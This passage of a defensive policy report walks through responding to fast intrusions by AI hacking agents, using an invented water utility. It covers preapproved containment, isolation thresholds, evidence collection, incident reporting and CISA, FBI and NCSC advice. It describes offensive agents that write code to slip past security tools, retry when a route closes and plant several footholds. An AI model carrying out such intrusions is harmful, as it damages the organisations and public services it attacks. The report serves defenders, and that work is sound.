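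Part of this argument is weaker for containment than for defence in general, because software can easily check whether it has disconnected a machine. It can't easily tell whether the intruder has gone. The argument about live systems still applies in full, since a simple script that wrongly disconnects the billing server does as much damage as an AI agent that makes the same mistake.

The political problems are also easier to solve before an attack than during one. Heaton (2026), in *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*, gives the example of getting a firewall change approved when nobody is certain what it might break. Preapproval settles who may make the change, and testing shows what it breaks. Heaton, a technology adviser, says a director can sometimes remove such an obstacle in an afternoon, which no security product can do.

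Still, the FBI and the NCSC disagree less than they seem to, because Chismon is discussing AI agents that choose their own actions, while a fixed rule can do what the FBI recommends. Palo Alto Networks' *Crossing the Autonomy Threshold* also distinguishes automated systems from autonomous ones. Scripts and decision trees speed up a response in a particular situation but may not work in others.

Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, wants defenders to go much further. It argues that if an attacker uses agents for 90 per cent of an attack, defenders must use them for 90 per cent of their own work, including investigation and repair. That doesn't follow, because mistakes can hurt a defender far more than an attacker. Cairn could try 30,000 wrong passwords at a university and lose only time, but a defending agent that disconnected 30,000 wrong machines would be a disaster. The right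 share depends on how often the defenders' software is wrong and how much damage each mistake does.

Chismon suggests judging whether to automate an action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Isolating one office laptop is a good candidate because it affects one person, the result is predictable and a technician can reconnect the laptop in minutes. Cutting the link to the pumps is a poor candidate because it could affect every customer and staff may not know how the pumps will behave without the link. Heaton adds that the NCSC considers it safest to start with automation that advises a person, covers a limited set of systems and is easy to undo.

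The NCSC hopes to need less human involvement eventually. Its planned Cyber Shield would use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure. According to Computer Weekly, the NCSC envisions "red" agents that attack and "blue" agents that defend working together "without necessarily needing human intervention". But Chismon acknowledges that nobody has yet worked out how to make autonomous defensive actions safe enough to deploy.

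CISA cites no exercise or incident in which preapproved or automatic containment stopped an AOF. Balassone and colleagues' experiments are some of the closest evidence, and their results for ordinary office networks are discouraging. The AI defenders on those networks lost machines in every run, even though they could lock accounts without approval. Those defenders were agents that chose their own actions, so the experiments don't directly test the fixed rules that an organisation could use to follow the FBI's advice.

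### When isolation is worth the cost

A simple calculation shows which machines an organisation can afford to isolate on an uncertain alarm. Let p be the chance that the alarm is real, L the loss from waiting if it is, and C the cost of isolating the machine by mistake. Waiting has an expected loss of p × L. Isolating has an expected loss of (1 − p) × C. It is therefore better to isolate when:

p × L > (1 − p) × C

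Equivalently, isolation is justified when the chance p is greater than C ÷ (L + C). The dollar amounts are illustrative.

| System | L | C | Isolate if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office server | $400,000 | $20,000 | 20,000 ÷ 420,000, or about 5% |
| Plant control system | $400,000 | $1,000,000 | 1,000,000 ÷ 1,400,000, or about 71% |

A threshold of 5 per cent sounds easy to reach, but many alarms fall short of it. The utility's paired rule (a burst plus a new outgoing connection) produces about 175 false alarms a year and catches 72 per cent of intrusions. With one intrusion a year, the chance that any given alarm is real is:

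0.72 ÷ (175 + 0.72) = 0.4%

If the utility isolated an office server automatically after each of these alarms, the mistaken isolations would cost about $3.5 million a year (175 × $20,000), while isolating servers would prevent an average loss of $288,000 (0.72 × $400,000). The utility should have this alarm wake a technician and isolate servers automatically only when it has better evidence.

The same alarm can still trigger a cheaper action. At 0.4 per cent, an automatic action is worthwhile if a mistake costs less than about $1,600. Making an employee log in again takes a few minutes, so the utility could automate that now.

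A decoy password gives much better evidence. Suppose it produces one false alarm every two years and half of all intruders try it. With one intrusion a year, real and false alarms are equally common, so p is 50 per cent. At these prices, that easily justifies isolating an office server, but not the plant control system.

The rule leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- The loss from waiting probably differs between systems. If an attacker could do $4 million of damage to the plant, its threshold would fall from 71 per cent to 20 per cent.
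- Isolation may interrupt service even when the alarm is real. If staff pay C either way, they should isolate only when p × L is greater than C. With the plant's figures in the table, that never happens, even if they are certain.
- Isolation may not stop the attack. If it prevents only half of the loss, the threshold for the office server rises from 5 per cent to about 9 per cent.
- Staff may have a third choice, such as blocking one connection or spending five minutes checking.
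- Dollars are a poor measure of danger to people. A utility shouldn't cut off the equipment that controls water treatment just because the sum favours it.

Staff also have to estimate p, often with little evidence. Amazon executives believe attackers can blend in even when their tools leave recognisable traces (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time*). The calculation is therefore more useful for comparing systems before an incident than for producing an exact answer during one.

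Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States, faced this choice in 2021. An employee found a ransom note on the company's business network shortly before 5 a.m. on 7 May. A control-room supervisor ordered a halt, and staff had shut down the whole pipeline by 6:10, as chief executive Joseph Blount told a Senate committee the following month. The company feared that the malware would spread to the systems that run the pipeline. Fuel ran short in several states before the pipeline began restarting five days later. People close to the equipment acted within about an hour, but the shutdown also caused most of the disruption that the public noticed.

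### Actions that nobody has tested

The testing CISA calls for matters as much as the preapproval, because an approved plan can still fail. The utility might plan to isolate machines through its endpoint protection, then discover during an attack that the gateway can't run that software. The technician's account might lack a necessary permission. The billing server might also run the office telephones, so isolating it would cut off the people trying to coordinate the response.

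Staff can find most of these problems by practising isolation on a quiet afternoon. They can isolate a spare laptop first, then a server during planned maintenance, and record how long it takes and what stops working. They should practise reconnecting the machine too, because technicians will hesitate to isolate a machine if they don't know how to reconnect it. The operators should attend any test that involves the pumps and confirm that they can run the pumps by hand.

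A tabletop discussion can reveal confusion about who is in charge, but it won't reveal a missing permission. Eichenbaum wants the government to run exercises that test whether operators can maintain essential services during a breach. The FBI says traditional penetration tests measure resilience only against attacks at human pace, and it recommends automated testing. To test containment, the utility could ask an authorised tester to run an agent in a separate test network while a technician responds using the actual playbook. The utility could then replace the invented figures in the three-hour example with its own results.

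### The foothold that staff miss

An intruder may have several ways back in by the time staff disconnect the first machine. Besides web shells and added application credentials, the FBI saw ARTEX users install remote-control programs and create SSH keys, which let their holder log in to a server without a password. If the agent put a web shell on a billing server at minute 60 and the technician isolates only the gateway at minute 85, the intrusion continues from the billing server.

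Several agents can also attack different parts of the network at once. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, from Palo Alto Networks' incident-response team, Unit 42, describes a ransomware case in which each agent attacked a different layer of a company's defences. Unit 42 compares the result to work that would normally take several teams of human testers about two weeks. Stopping one of those agents would not necessarily have stopped the rest.

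With a quiet human spy, investigators sometimes watch for days until they have found every foothold, then remove them all together so that the spy gets no warning. Waiting that long is risky with an agent that may reach privileged access within three hours. Acting early is also risky, because the agent detects that a route has closed and tries another. For a fast, noisy intrusion, the utility should usually isolate what it knows about immediately and assume that it has missed something.

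The playbook can make staff less likely to miss part of the intrusion by treating a machine and its connections as a unit. When staff isolate the gateway, they also cancel every credential stored on it and check each machine it has contacted since the attack began. For the next few days, alarms from those machines should go straight to a person.

### Passwords that change while sessions stay open

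Resetting a stolen password stops new logins but may leave the intruder logged in. Many services accept a session token for a set time, often about an hour, without checking the password again. If the intruder gets a one-hour token at minute 80 and the technician resets the password at minute 85, the token still works for another 55 minutes, and an agent can do a lot in that time.

Windows networks have a similar weakness. Their login tickets last up to ten hours by default, and changing a password doesn't cancel tickets already issued. The FBI saw ARTEX's agents try and fail to spread using stolen tickets.

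That is why the identity playbook ends open sessions before it resets the password. Some services have a button for this, but others accept an existing token until it expires, whatever the administrator does. Staff can test a service by logging in with a test account, revoking its access and trying to continue in the old window. If the old window still works, they need to cut the connection, for example by isolating the computer that holds the token. The FBI's advice to give programs short-lived tokens also helps, because a ten-minute token is nearly useless by the time staff have reset everything else.

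### Attackers who provoke a shutdown

Automatic containment gives attackers a new way to cause harm, because they can trigger it on purpose. The simplest method is to enter wrong passwords. If the eight organisations that Storm-0940 targeted with password guesses in October had locked every account involved, each would have lost the use of 41 accounts on average, without a single successful guess. An attacker could disrupt a hospital this way with very little effort.

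Blocking the source of the guesses is safer than locking the accounts, though it works less well when attackers hide behind many proxies. Acting only on signs that are hard to fake from outside also helps. An attempt to use the decoy password from the gateway is one such sign, because only someone who has already got in can make it, whereas anyone on the internet can produce a failed login.

Organisations can also limit how much a rule may do without a person's approval. The utility might let software isolate up to five office computers an hour and require approval for any more. This caps the damage from a provoked shutdown, or from a faulty software update that makes every computer look infected. However, an attacker who knows about the limit could set off alarms on five unimportant laptops, then attack a server while the rule waits for approval. Separate limits for laptops and servers make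 this harder, and the system should phone whoever is on call as soon as either limit is reached.

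## Preserving evidence, reporting and getting help

Isolating a machine stops an intruder from using it, but doesn't show how they got in, what they took or where else they went. Staff need evidence to answer those questions, and restarting the machine or installing a patch can destroy it. CISA therefore asks organisations to practise collecting four kinds of evidence from their "major enterprise platforms", but doesn't say which platforms it means. At the water utility, they would include the login gateway, the Windows servers and the cloud accounts that staff use for email.

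### What each kind of evidence holds

The times in this table are illustrative. They assume a server with 32 gigabytes of memory and a two-terabyte disk, and a copying speed of 100 megabytes a second.

| Evidence | What it holds | When it disappears | Time to collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory capture | Running programs, open connections, passwords and keys in use, and malicious code that was never on the disk | At once if the machine restarts or loses power; parts of it change every second | About 5 minutes |
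| Support bundle | Settings, logs and crash reports that an appliance packages for its manufacturer's technicians | Within hours or days, as new log entries replace old ones; sooner if staff restart or update the device | Perhaps 10 minutes |
| Individual files | A web shell, a suspicious program or one log | When the intruder deletes them or staff clean up | Seconds |
| Disk image | Everything on the disk, often including traces of deleted files | Gradually, as new data overwrites deleted files; at once if staff rebuild the machine | About 5½ hours |

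Memory is the evidence to collect first because it is the first to be lost, and because some intruders leave traces nowhere else. It may also hold the key to an encrypted disk, so if staff switch off the server without having saved the recovery key, they may end up with a disk image that nobody can read.

Staff can collect evidence without delaying containment by cutting a machine's network connections and leaving its power on. In the three-hour example, copying the server's memory first would delay isolation by five minutes, but copying the disk first would take longer than the attack. The utility should isolate the server, then copy its memory, then its disk. Isolating first loses a little evidence. The machine's own list of open connections soon goes out of date, though the firewall should have a record of them, and a few malicious programs delete themselves when they lose contact with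 their operator.

Evidence is easier to preserve on a server that runs as a virtual machine. The software that manages the virtual machine can save a snapshot of its memory and disk from outside, where an intruder who controls only that server can't interfere.

### One compromised gateway

The gateway is harder because its owner can see so little inside it. A technician might work in this order:

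1. Block the gateway's connections at the neighbouring firewall or switch, and leave it running.
2. Ask a colleague to cancel every credential stored on it.
3. Connect a clean laptop by cable and capture the memory, if the manufacturer provides a way to do so.
4. Download the support bundle.
5. Save the firewall's record of every machine the gateway contacted, along with the SIEM's copy of its logs.
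6. Copy the disk, or ask the manufacturer how to. If nobody can copy it, keep the device and install a replacement.
7. Only then patch, reset or rebuild it.

The technician should use an account that works only on the gateway, because an intruder who controls the device can record any password typed into it. The bundle often contains passwords and a map of the network, so staff shouldn't email it around. Because the compromised device produces the bundle, an intruder may have removed entries from it. Comparing it with the firewall's records can help reveal what is missing.

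For each copy, staff should note who made it and when, then calculate a hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file. An investigator can later use the hash to confirm that the copy hasn't changed.

Practice matters because it can reveal small practical problems. The manufacturer's support login may belong to someone who left last year, or the only spare drive may be too small. The utility can check for such problems in an afternoon by downloading one bundle and making sure someone can open it.

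### One compromised cloud account

Most of the evidence of an intrusion into an employee's cloud account is in the provider's logs and the account's settings, and there is no machine for staff to copy. The main danger is that staff clean up the account before recording what the intruder changed.

1. Lock the intruder out, as in the identity playbook, but don't remove anything yet. Disable the account rather than deleting it, because deletion may remove its mailbox and settings.
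2. Export the sign-in and activity logs, including those for applications. Some services keep them for only a week or a month, depending on the subscription.
3. Record the account's email-forwarding rules, login devices, administrator roles and connected applications. Then remove whatever the intruder added.
4. Take a snapshot of any virtual servers the intruder created before shutting them down.
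5. Capture the memory of the employee's laptop, in case the attacker stole a session token from it.

The utility can also use the exported logs to see which files and messages the account opened, which it will need to know when it decides whom to notify.

### Whom to tell

After an attack, CISA leads "asset response" (technical help for the victim and others at risk), according to FEMA's *Planning Considerations for Cyber Incidents* (2024). The FBI investigates the attackers. CrimConsortium's *Communications, public affairs, and legal*, a planning summary for universities, suggests considering a report to both CISA and the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). CISA's alert doesn't give a contact for either.

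Only federal civilian agencies currently have to report incidents to CISA (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Everyone else can report voluntarily, and a federal programme can protect what they submit from public disclosure. On 9 November CISA introduced a more detailed form, which covers the type of attack and uses MITRE ATT&CK terms for the attacker's behaviour. CISA expects the extra detail to help it recognise when seemingly unrelated incidents are part of the same campaign.

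A company that doesn't have to report to CISA may still have to report to others. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* points out that a utility may have to report one incident to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. State laws, contracts and insurance policies can require more reports. Planned rules on sensitive government data will require federal contractors to report breaches within 72 hours, according to Starks (2026) in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data*. The utility should list its reporting duties before an attack, with a phone number beside each.

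### The unfinished CIRCIA rule

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require many private organisations to report cyber incidents once CISA's rule takes effect. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 legal deadline for finishing it. It sent a final version to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and according to Mascellino, the rule was still pending on 10 November.

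Under the rule, covered organisations would have 72 hours to report a serious incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. The 72 hours would start when the organisation reasonably believes the incident has happened, so an organisation that takes two weeks to notice an intrusion would not break the rule by that delay alone.

The government hasn't released the rule's final text. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, an October post from the law firm Wiley Rein, says it is unclear how far CISA changed its proposal after companies objected to its scope, its deadlines and its overlap with other rules. So the water utility can't yet be sure whether the rule will cover it or exactly what it would have to report.

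### Why an early report can help the next target

An attacker who needs three hours for each victim could finish 24 attacks, one after another, before the first victim's 72-hour legal deadline for reporting. Reports filed by that deadline may give the government good records, but a warning has to come sooner to help the next target.

Harry Thomas of Frenos told Zurier the aim is that if the FBI sees the same attack at three companies, the fourth should hear about it in time to act. CISA has told public safety organisations that some of them learn of an attack only when an outsider such as the FBI informs them.

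Early reports are also more useful because the attackers' addresses soon go out of date. The utility's first report can be short, and staff can add to it later. It should include when the attack began, which product the intruder came through, which credentials they took and which addresses they used.

A quick report can help even when the attacker moves faster than the warning. Storm-0940's software tried stolen logins on ConnectWise's customers far faster than any agency could have warned them. But a login attempt is only the first step of an intrusion, and a customer warned the same day can still disable the stolen credential and look for anything the intruder left behind.

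A law that shields companies from some lawsuits when they share information about threats was due to lapse on 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it through 2035. If it lapses, a company could still report an attack, but its lawyers might want more time to check what it shares, which could delay the report.

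### What service providers should tell their customers

When an attacker gets in through a supplier, the supplier often knows first. CISA's alert refers suppliers to the agency's *Communicating Under Pressure* (2026), published on 2 September with contributions from the FBI and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It covers all service outages, including accidental ones, and draws on the Cloudflare outage of November 2025.

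Most of the advice concerns preparation. A provider should decide beforehand what counts as a serious incident, who leads the response and who speaks in public. It should keep customers and reporters from interrupting its engineers, and test a backup way of reaching people in case its email is down or the attacker is reading it.

The first message should say which systems are affected, what users will notice and, if the provider knows it, the cause. The guidance warns against vague terms such as "service degradation" and against opening with reassurance. Customers need to know what to do, or that they needn't do anything. The provider should then post updates in one place with the time on each, even when it has nothing new to report.

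The agencies warn that sharing too much detail during an attack could tip off the intruder or help them attack other customers with similar systems. They let each provider decide how much to disclose and set no deadline for the first message. In a case like ConnectWise's, a provider could tell customers privately which application to disable and publish the technical explanation later. Waiting for the full explanation before telling customers anything would needlessly leave them exposed.

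The guidance is less helpful when an intrusion causes no outage. A thief using a supplier's credentials may not disrupt anything, so a provider that watches only for outages might never start its communication plan. The provider should add stolen customer credentials to its list of serious incidents.

### Whether response firms have time

Many organisations rely on outside incident responders, specialists who investigate an intrusion and help remove the intruder. In October some response firms ran out of staff. Most of the 16 response, technology and insurance firms that Reuters surveyed reported sharp rises in breaches, and many put the increase between 30 and 100 per cent. Reuters published the results on 30 November, and Claims Journal reprinted the story as *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026).

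Greig describes that range as an increase over last year, but some firms compared October with the rest of 2026. The firms also counted different things:

| Firm | What it reported for October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sygnia | Three times as many attacks as a year earlier |
| Cisco | More than double its average number of incidents for 2026 |
| Kroll | Up 72% on a year earlier |
| LevelBlue | Up 60% on a year earlier |
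| Rapid7 | Up 41% on a year earlier, but no rise in severe incidents |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Up 27% on a year earlier |
| Sophos | No change in incidents, but 23% more billable hours |
| Huntress | No change in incidents |

Sygnia's chief executive, Guy Segal, said the company turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had from January to June. He didn't give the number, and Sygnia may have turned away very few in those six months.

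The survey is good evidence of a shortage at several firms in one unusual month, but weaker evidence that AI caused it. The sixteen firms aren't a random sample, they benefit when demand looks high, and Rapid7's Christiaan Beek was wary of the idea that attackers using AI were overwhelming defenders. Sophos's figures suggest that a shortage could also arise because each incident takes more work. If all its extra hours went on incidents, each one took about 23 per cent more work, so the same staff could handle about 19 per cent fewer.

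Organisations without a retainer, a contract signed before any attack, are in the worst position. Sygnia, for example, had no room for new business. A retainer usually puts a customer ahead of them, but it doesn't guarantee quick help when everybody calls at once. GuidePoint Security told Reuters that its regular customers' calls for response teams had risen fivefold. Before signing, the utility should ask how soon an investigator will start work, rather than how soon someone will answer the phone.

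### CISA's own capacity

CISA helps victims for free, but it has far fewer staff than two years ago. At least 998 employees, more than a third of the workforce, quit, were laid off or moved elsewhere in the first year of President Trump's second term, according to Utility Dive. CISA also closed offices that worked with states, companies and foreign allies. In June 2026 it had about 2,200 staff, though it was authorised to have 3,400, according to Daily Security Review's *CISA Faces $700M More Cuts as Mullin Signals Restructure*.

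CISA is hiring again. *CISA head says agency must change quickly* (Smalley, 2026) reports that about 250 recruits were waiting for security clearances in September. *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026) reports that by late November roughly 400 candidates were going through hiring or clearance, and CISA planned at least 600 more hires. If all 1,000 joined the 2,200 people CISA had in June and nobody left, it would have about 3,200 people, still fewer than its authorised size.

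Those plans also conflict with the administration's 2027 budget proposal, which would eliminate nearly 900 positions. House Democrats pointed this out in an August letter asking Congress's audit office to investigate the cuts (Office of Rep. Walkinshaw, 2026). Michael LoSapio, the nominee for CISA director, gave senators only general answers about restoring the agency's capacity (Geller, 2026, *Trump's CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities*).

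Small operators may feel the loss of field staff most. An employee told Cybersecurity Dive in 2025 that the number of CISA cybersecurity advisers, who connect companies with federal help, had fallen from about 164 to about 97, or roughly two for each state. CISA may have replaced some of them since, because acting director Nick Andersen has made regional staff a hiring priority.

Headcounts don't measure how quickly CISA helps a victim. House Democrats concede in their letter that little is known about how the cuts have affected CISA's services, and Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting director, said in January that the agency had the staff it needed. But Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) quotes an industry source who said the cuts had made it harder for companies to know whom to give threat information to. That problem delays warnings however good the remaining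 staff are. The utility should report to CISA and hope for help, but its plan should work even if none comes.

### Sharing a night watch

A small operator can't fill the gap by hiring. Keeping one person at a screen day and night takes 168 hours a week, which is 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about six allowing for holidays and illness. The utility can't spare that many. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security told Zurier that organisations need to "staff up now", but he expects pay to rise sharply, which would make experienced people even harder for a small utility to afford.

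Thomas and Louis Eichenbaum of ColorTokens want the federal government to help pay for regional response teams and round-the-clock monitoring shared by small operators. Thomas wants responders who understand industrial systems, as well as help training and keeping the staff who know how each plant runs. Eichenbaum would also give operators detection rules for the tools they already own. Roy Katmor of Orchid Security prefers funding for defensive automation and wider access to current threat information. All three work for security vendors that could profit from such spending.

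Sharing analysts still makes sense. If six analysts cost $720,000 a year, one utility couldn't afford them, but 20 utilities would pay only $36,000 each. If each utility produced one false alarm every two days, as the paired rule does at its best, the centre would get ten a day and spend two and a half hours checking them.

That changes if the alarms have a common cause. If each utility had 24 false alarms a day, as in the earlier example, the centre would get 480, which would take 120 hours to check. With one person on duty at a time, it can do only 24 hours of checking a day. A shared centre therefore needs well-tuned rules before it takes on more customers.

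Each operator would also have to preapprove a few containment steps for the centre, because analysts who can only telephone still have to wake someone at the utility. An account that can disconnect machines at 20 utilities is an attractive target, much like ConnectWise's application, so it should have no other permissions.

Regional responders would rarely arrive within three hours, so they would be more useful for finding attackers' footholds and restarting equipment than for stopping a fast attack. They could also run short of people on the worst days, since one compromised supplier might let attackers reach every utility in the region.

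### What the utility can do with the staff it has

None of these proposals will help the utility this winter. Its cheapest option is to expose fewer systems to the internet during the 14 hours when nobody reads alarms. If no one needs to work from home between 8 p.m. and 6 a.m., the firewall can block the login gateway from the internet for those ten hours. The payment website has to stay up, and the technician on call needs the separate backup connection.

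Staff can take turns carrying the on-call phone. With four people, each would be on call one week in four. The utility should pay them for being on call and let them start late after a bad night. *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (Sabin, 2026) reports that attacks and false alarms are already wearing down defenders at much larger organisations.

The person on call also needs a printed contact sheet, because the computers that hold the contact list may be under attack. It should have phone numbers for the plant operator on duty, the response firm, the insurer, the gateway's manufacturer, CISA, the nearest FBI office and a neighbouring utility. The two utilities could agree to lend each other a technician, so that one person could copy the gateway's memory while the other cancels its credentials.

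## What is new in the advice and what is old

A security manager who read the alert in early December would have recognised most of it. Otto calls its measures "long-standing", and a comparison with three older sets of CISA advice bears this out:

- The *Cross-Sector Cybersecurity Performance Goals*, a voluntary list of basic protections for critical infrastructure. CISA published it in October 2022, revised it in March 2023 and issued a second version in December 2025.
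- The *StopRansomware Guide*, which dates from 2020. CISA expanded it in 2023 with the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and an information-sharing body for state and local governments.
- The *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* of November 2021, which set out standard procedures for federal civilian agencies.

The table uses the 2020 to 2023 texts where it can, because any measure found there is years older than ARTEX.

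| Measure in the alert | Closest earlier advice from CISA | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Limit internet-facing assets | Performance Goals (2022): keep exploitable services off the internet, or add compensating controls | Unchanged |
| Manage patches | BOD 26-04 (June 2026) | Unchanged |
| Adopt phishing-resistant MFA | Performance Goals and StopRansomware Guide (both 2023) | Unchanged |
| Use least privilege | StopRansomware Guide (2020) | Sharpened: CISA now names public-facing appliances and service principals |
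| Segment networks | StopRansomware Guide (2020) | Unchanged |
| Collect and offload logs | Performance Goals (2022): store logs centrally and restrict who can change them | Unchanged |
| Improve detections | Performance Goals (2022): alarms for repeated failed logins and disabled logging; StopRansomware Guide (2023): signs of data theft | Sharpened: any burst, any disabled security tool, any unusual outgoing traffic |
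| Rehearse response plans | Federal playbooks (2021); Performance Goals (2022): drills at least once a year | Partly new: a playbook for API authorisation abuse |
| Designate people for containment | Federal playbooks (2021): a list of containment steps | Sharpened: approve and test the steps beforehand |
| Practise forensic collection | StopRansomware Guide (2020): disk images and memory captures | Sharpened: CISA adds support bundles |

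Five of the ten measures are unchanged, four are more specific and one is partly new. The unchanged measures are about preventing or recording an intrusion. The changes mostly concern what staff do once an attacker is inside.

Some of the sharper wording is also older than it looks. CISA warned about service principals in January 2021, after Russian spies broke into the software company SolarWinds and its customers and added their own credentials to applications in victims' Microsoft cloud accounts. That warning appeared in a technical advisory about one campaign, and CISA has now included it in general advice that a small utility might read.

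### The detection signs

CISA's earlier advice on failed logins, in the Performance Goals, was narrower. It suggested an alarm after several consecutive failures in a short time, such as five in two minutes. That rule would probably have missed Storm-0940's password guessing in October. Spread evenly, those guesses came to about four an hour for each account, compared with 150 an hour in CISA's example. CISA now uses the phrase "high-volume bursts of activity", which covers guesses spread across many accounts as well as rapid scanning and directory searches. But it gives no example, so staff have to choose their own threshold.

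The advice on outgoing traffic has improved in a similar way. In the StopRansomware Guide, CISA and its partners told responders to look for particular programs that thieves use to copy data. A list of known programs is little help against an agent that writes its own, and Otto reports that Italy's cybersecurity agency saw agents write malicious code during an attack to get past security tools. CISA now tells defenders to look for traffic that differs from a system's normal operations, which can work even when the program is unfamiliar. This requires knowing what traffic is normal for each server.

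### The playbooks and preapproved actions

The federal playbooks contain one general procedure for incidents and another for vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. Together, these already cover break-ins through public systems, compromised administrator accounts and stolen keys, but the playbooks have no separate procedure for API authorisation abuse. CISA addressed the underlying flaw in a July 2023 advisory with Australia and the NSA about websites that show one customer another customer's records. That advisory was mainly for people who build and buy software, while the alert also advises incident responders on the problem.

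CISA describes these as playbooks for "AOF-enabled incidents" but sorts them by what the attacker exploited. This is sensible because a technician often can't tell during an intrusion whether an agent or a person stole a key, and the first step in either case is to revoke the key.

Preapproved containment is the most useful change in the alert, but the idea is older. The *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (2012), from the US standards agency NIST, already recommended deciding on containment strategies in advance. It also said an organisation's policy should state when the response team may disconnect equipment. CISA's 2021 playbooks for federal agencies, which follow the NIST guide, listed steps such as isolating systems and changing administrator passwords, and told agencies to weigh the effect on their services before choosing one. The alert tells organisations to weigh those effects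 before an attack and test the result.

Disconnecting a server at once conflicts with CISA's StopRansomware Guide, which advises victims to isolate machines in a coordinated way and to communicate by telephone, so that the intruder doesn't notice and react. CISA doesn't address this conflict. An organisation that uses both the guide and the new guidance should write down when each applies.

### What CISA left out

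CISA's alert explains how to keep attackers out, notice them and contain them, but it doesn't mention backups or explain how to restore what attackers destroy. The StopRansomware Guide's first recommendation is to keep offline, encrypted backups and test them regularly. An agent that reaches the invented water utility's backup server can delete every copy connected to it, so this advice matters at least as much as it did in 2020.

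The alert also has no advice on suppliers beyond a link to guidance on how they should communicate, even though the ConnectWise attack came through one. The Performance Goals include requirements that customers can put in supplier contracts, such as prompt notice of incidents.

The alert does not rate its ten measures, so small organisations that read only the alert also miss guidance on where to start. The 2023 edition of CISA's Performance Goals rated each goal by cost, impact and complexity, which let a small utility begin with the measures that were cheap and effective.

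### Guidance on an organisation's own agents

The alert is easy to confuse with *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May with the NSA and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. That guidance is for organisations that run AI agents themselves. The risks it covers include agents that gain more access than intended, behave unexpectedly or leave nobody clearly accountable for their actions. The agencies recommend limiting each agent's autonomy and never giving it unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems.

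A utility that uses no AI can ignore the May guidance but still needs the alert. A utility with an agent that resets staff passwords needs both, because an attacker who steals the agent's credentials can reset passwords too. Least privilege appears in both documents for this reason. A search of CISA's website may not return both documents, because the agency wrote "AI" in May and had switched to "SI" by December.

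### The FBI's Countershift campaign

The FBI's advice is broader than CISA's. Its Countershift campaign runs from Monday 30 November, the date on the alert, until 1 March, according to Constantin (2026) in *FBI Countershift runs 90 days across all 55 field offices*. Some reports connect it with 1 December because Director Kash Patel promoted it on X that day. Banks, small businesses, utilities, police departments and county governments can take part. The campaign builds on Operation Winter Shield, an earlier FBI awareness campaign that Otto says focused on Chinese threats.

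The FBI pairs six changes in attackers' behaviour with six responses. *As Threats Evolve, FBI Helps Operators Keep Pace* (gHale, 2026) sets them out in full.

| Response | What the FBI asks for | Whether CISA's alert covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Defend at machine speed | Decide in advance who can act; after a warning, confirm that every affected system is protected; cut off access to hijacked accounts | Partly, through preapproved actions |
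| Secure machine identities | Know what each key can reach and how to shut it off | Partly, through least privilege for service principals |
| Secure the software you trust | Check updates before installing them; be ready to remove a harmful one | No |
| Secure and harness SI | Use AI tools in defence, limit what they can do, and require a person's approval for important decisions | No, though CISA's May guidance covers the limits |
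| Verify who gets access | Confirm the identity of job applicants, employees and vendors before giving them accounts | No |
| Operate through disruption | Plan how to keep essential services running; make sure systems are safe before restoring them | No |

The FBI is a little more specific than CISA on containment. Constantin reports that Brett Leatherman, head of the FBI's Cyber Division, wants organisations to decide which protections can take effect automatically and who can approve a response that might interrupt an essential service. *FBI Countershift Pushes for Faster Cyber Response* (Mboizi, 2026) also highlights the second decision. The utility could use these decisions to draw up two lists, one of automatic actions and one of actions that need a named person's approval.

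The third response is in tension with CISA's advice to install updates promptly. The utility can do both by testing each update on one or two machines for a few hours, which leaves time to meet even a three-day deadline. This will catch an update that breaks something, but it may not catch one that an attacker has tampered with. The malicious code in SolarWinds' updates stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation. Being ready to remove an update is therefore as important as testing it first.

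The fifth response covers a gap in phishing-resistant MFA. If the utility hires an impostor under a false name, its IT staff will issue that person a genuine hardware key, and every login will look legitimate.

Jason Brown of the security company iCOUNTER told gHale that many of the changes the FBI describes involve third parties. He said most companies check their suppliers periodically, and those checks weren't designed to spot an attack already moving through a supplier. His description fits ConnectWise, because a good result on last year's questionnaire would not have alerted customers to a credential stolen this autumn.

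CircleID's *FBI Calls for Faster Cyber Defenses as AI Accelerates Attacks* reports that on 5 December the FBI also recommended automatic containment and short-lived tokens. The FBI further advised ranking vulnerabilities by the access they could give an attacker, and not only by conventional severity scores, because automated tools can combine several minor weaknesses into a serious attack.

The advice to consider how vulnerabilities combine is a useful correction to BOD 26-04, which judges them one at a time. Suppose one flaw in a utility's payment website reveals the names of staff accounts, and a second lets anyone guess passwords without limit. The directive might allow 14 or 60 days to fix each flaw, but together they could give an attacker a working login within hours. A person testing the site might not bother to connect two such unremarkable flaws, but an agent can try the combination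 with little effort.

### British and Canadian advice

The NCSC is even more confident than CISA that the basics work. Martin reports that the agency, in its 24 November post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, said good practice would prevent "nearly everything" it has seen. The agency ends the post by asking readers how their organisation would answer a series of questions. This suits a small organisation, because a question such as "who could switch off this key tonight?" exposes a missing answer faster than an instruction to use least privilege does.

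CISA and the NCSC both name ARTEX, Cairn and PentAGI. CISA also names HexStrike and CyberStrikeAI, while the NCSC adds RedAmon, Xalgorix and Darkmoon. The NCSC says that "different tools come and go".

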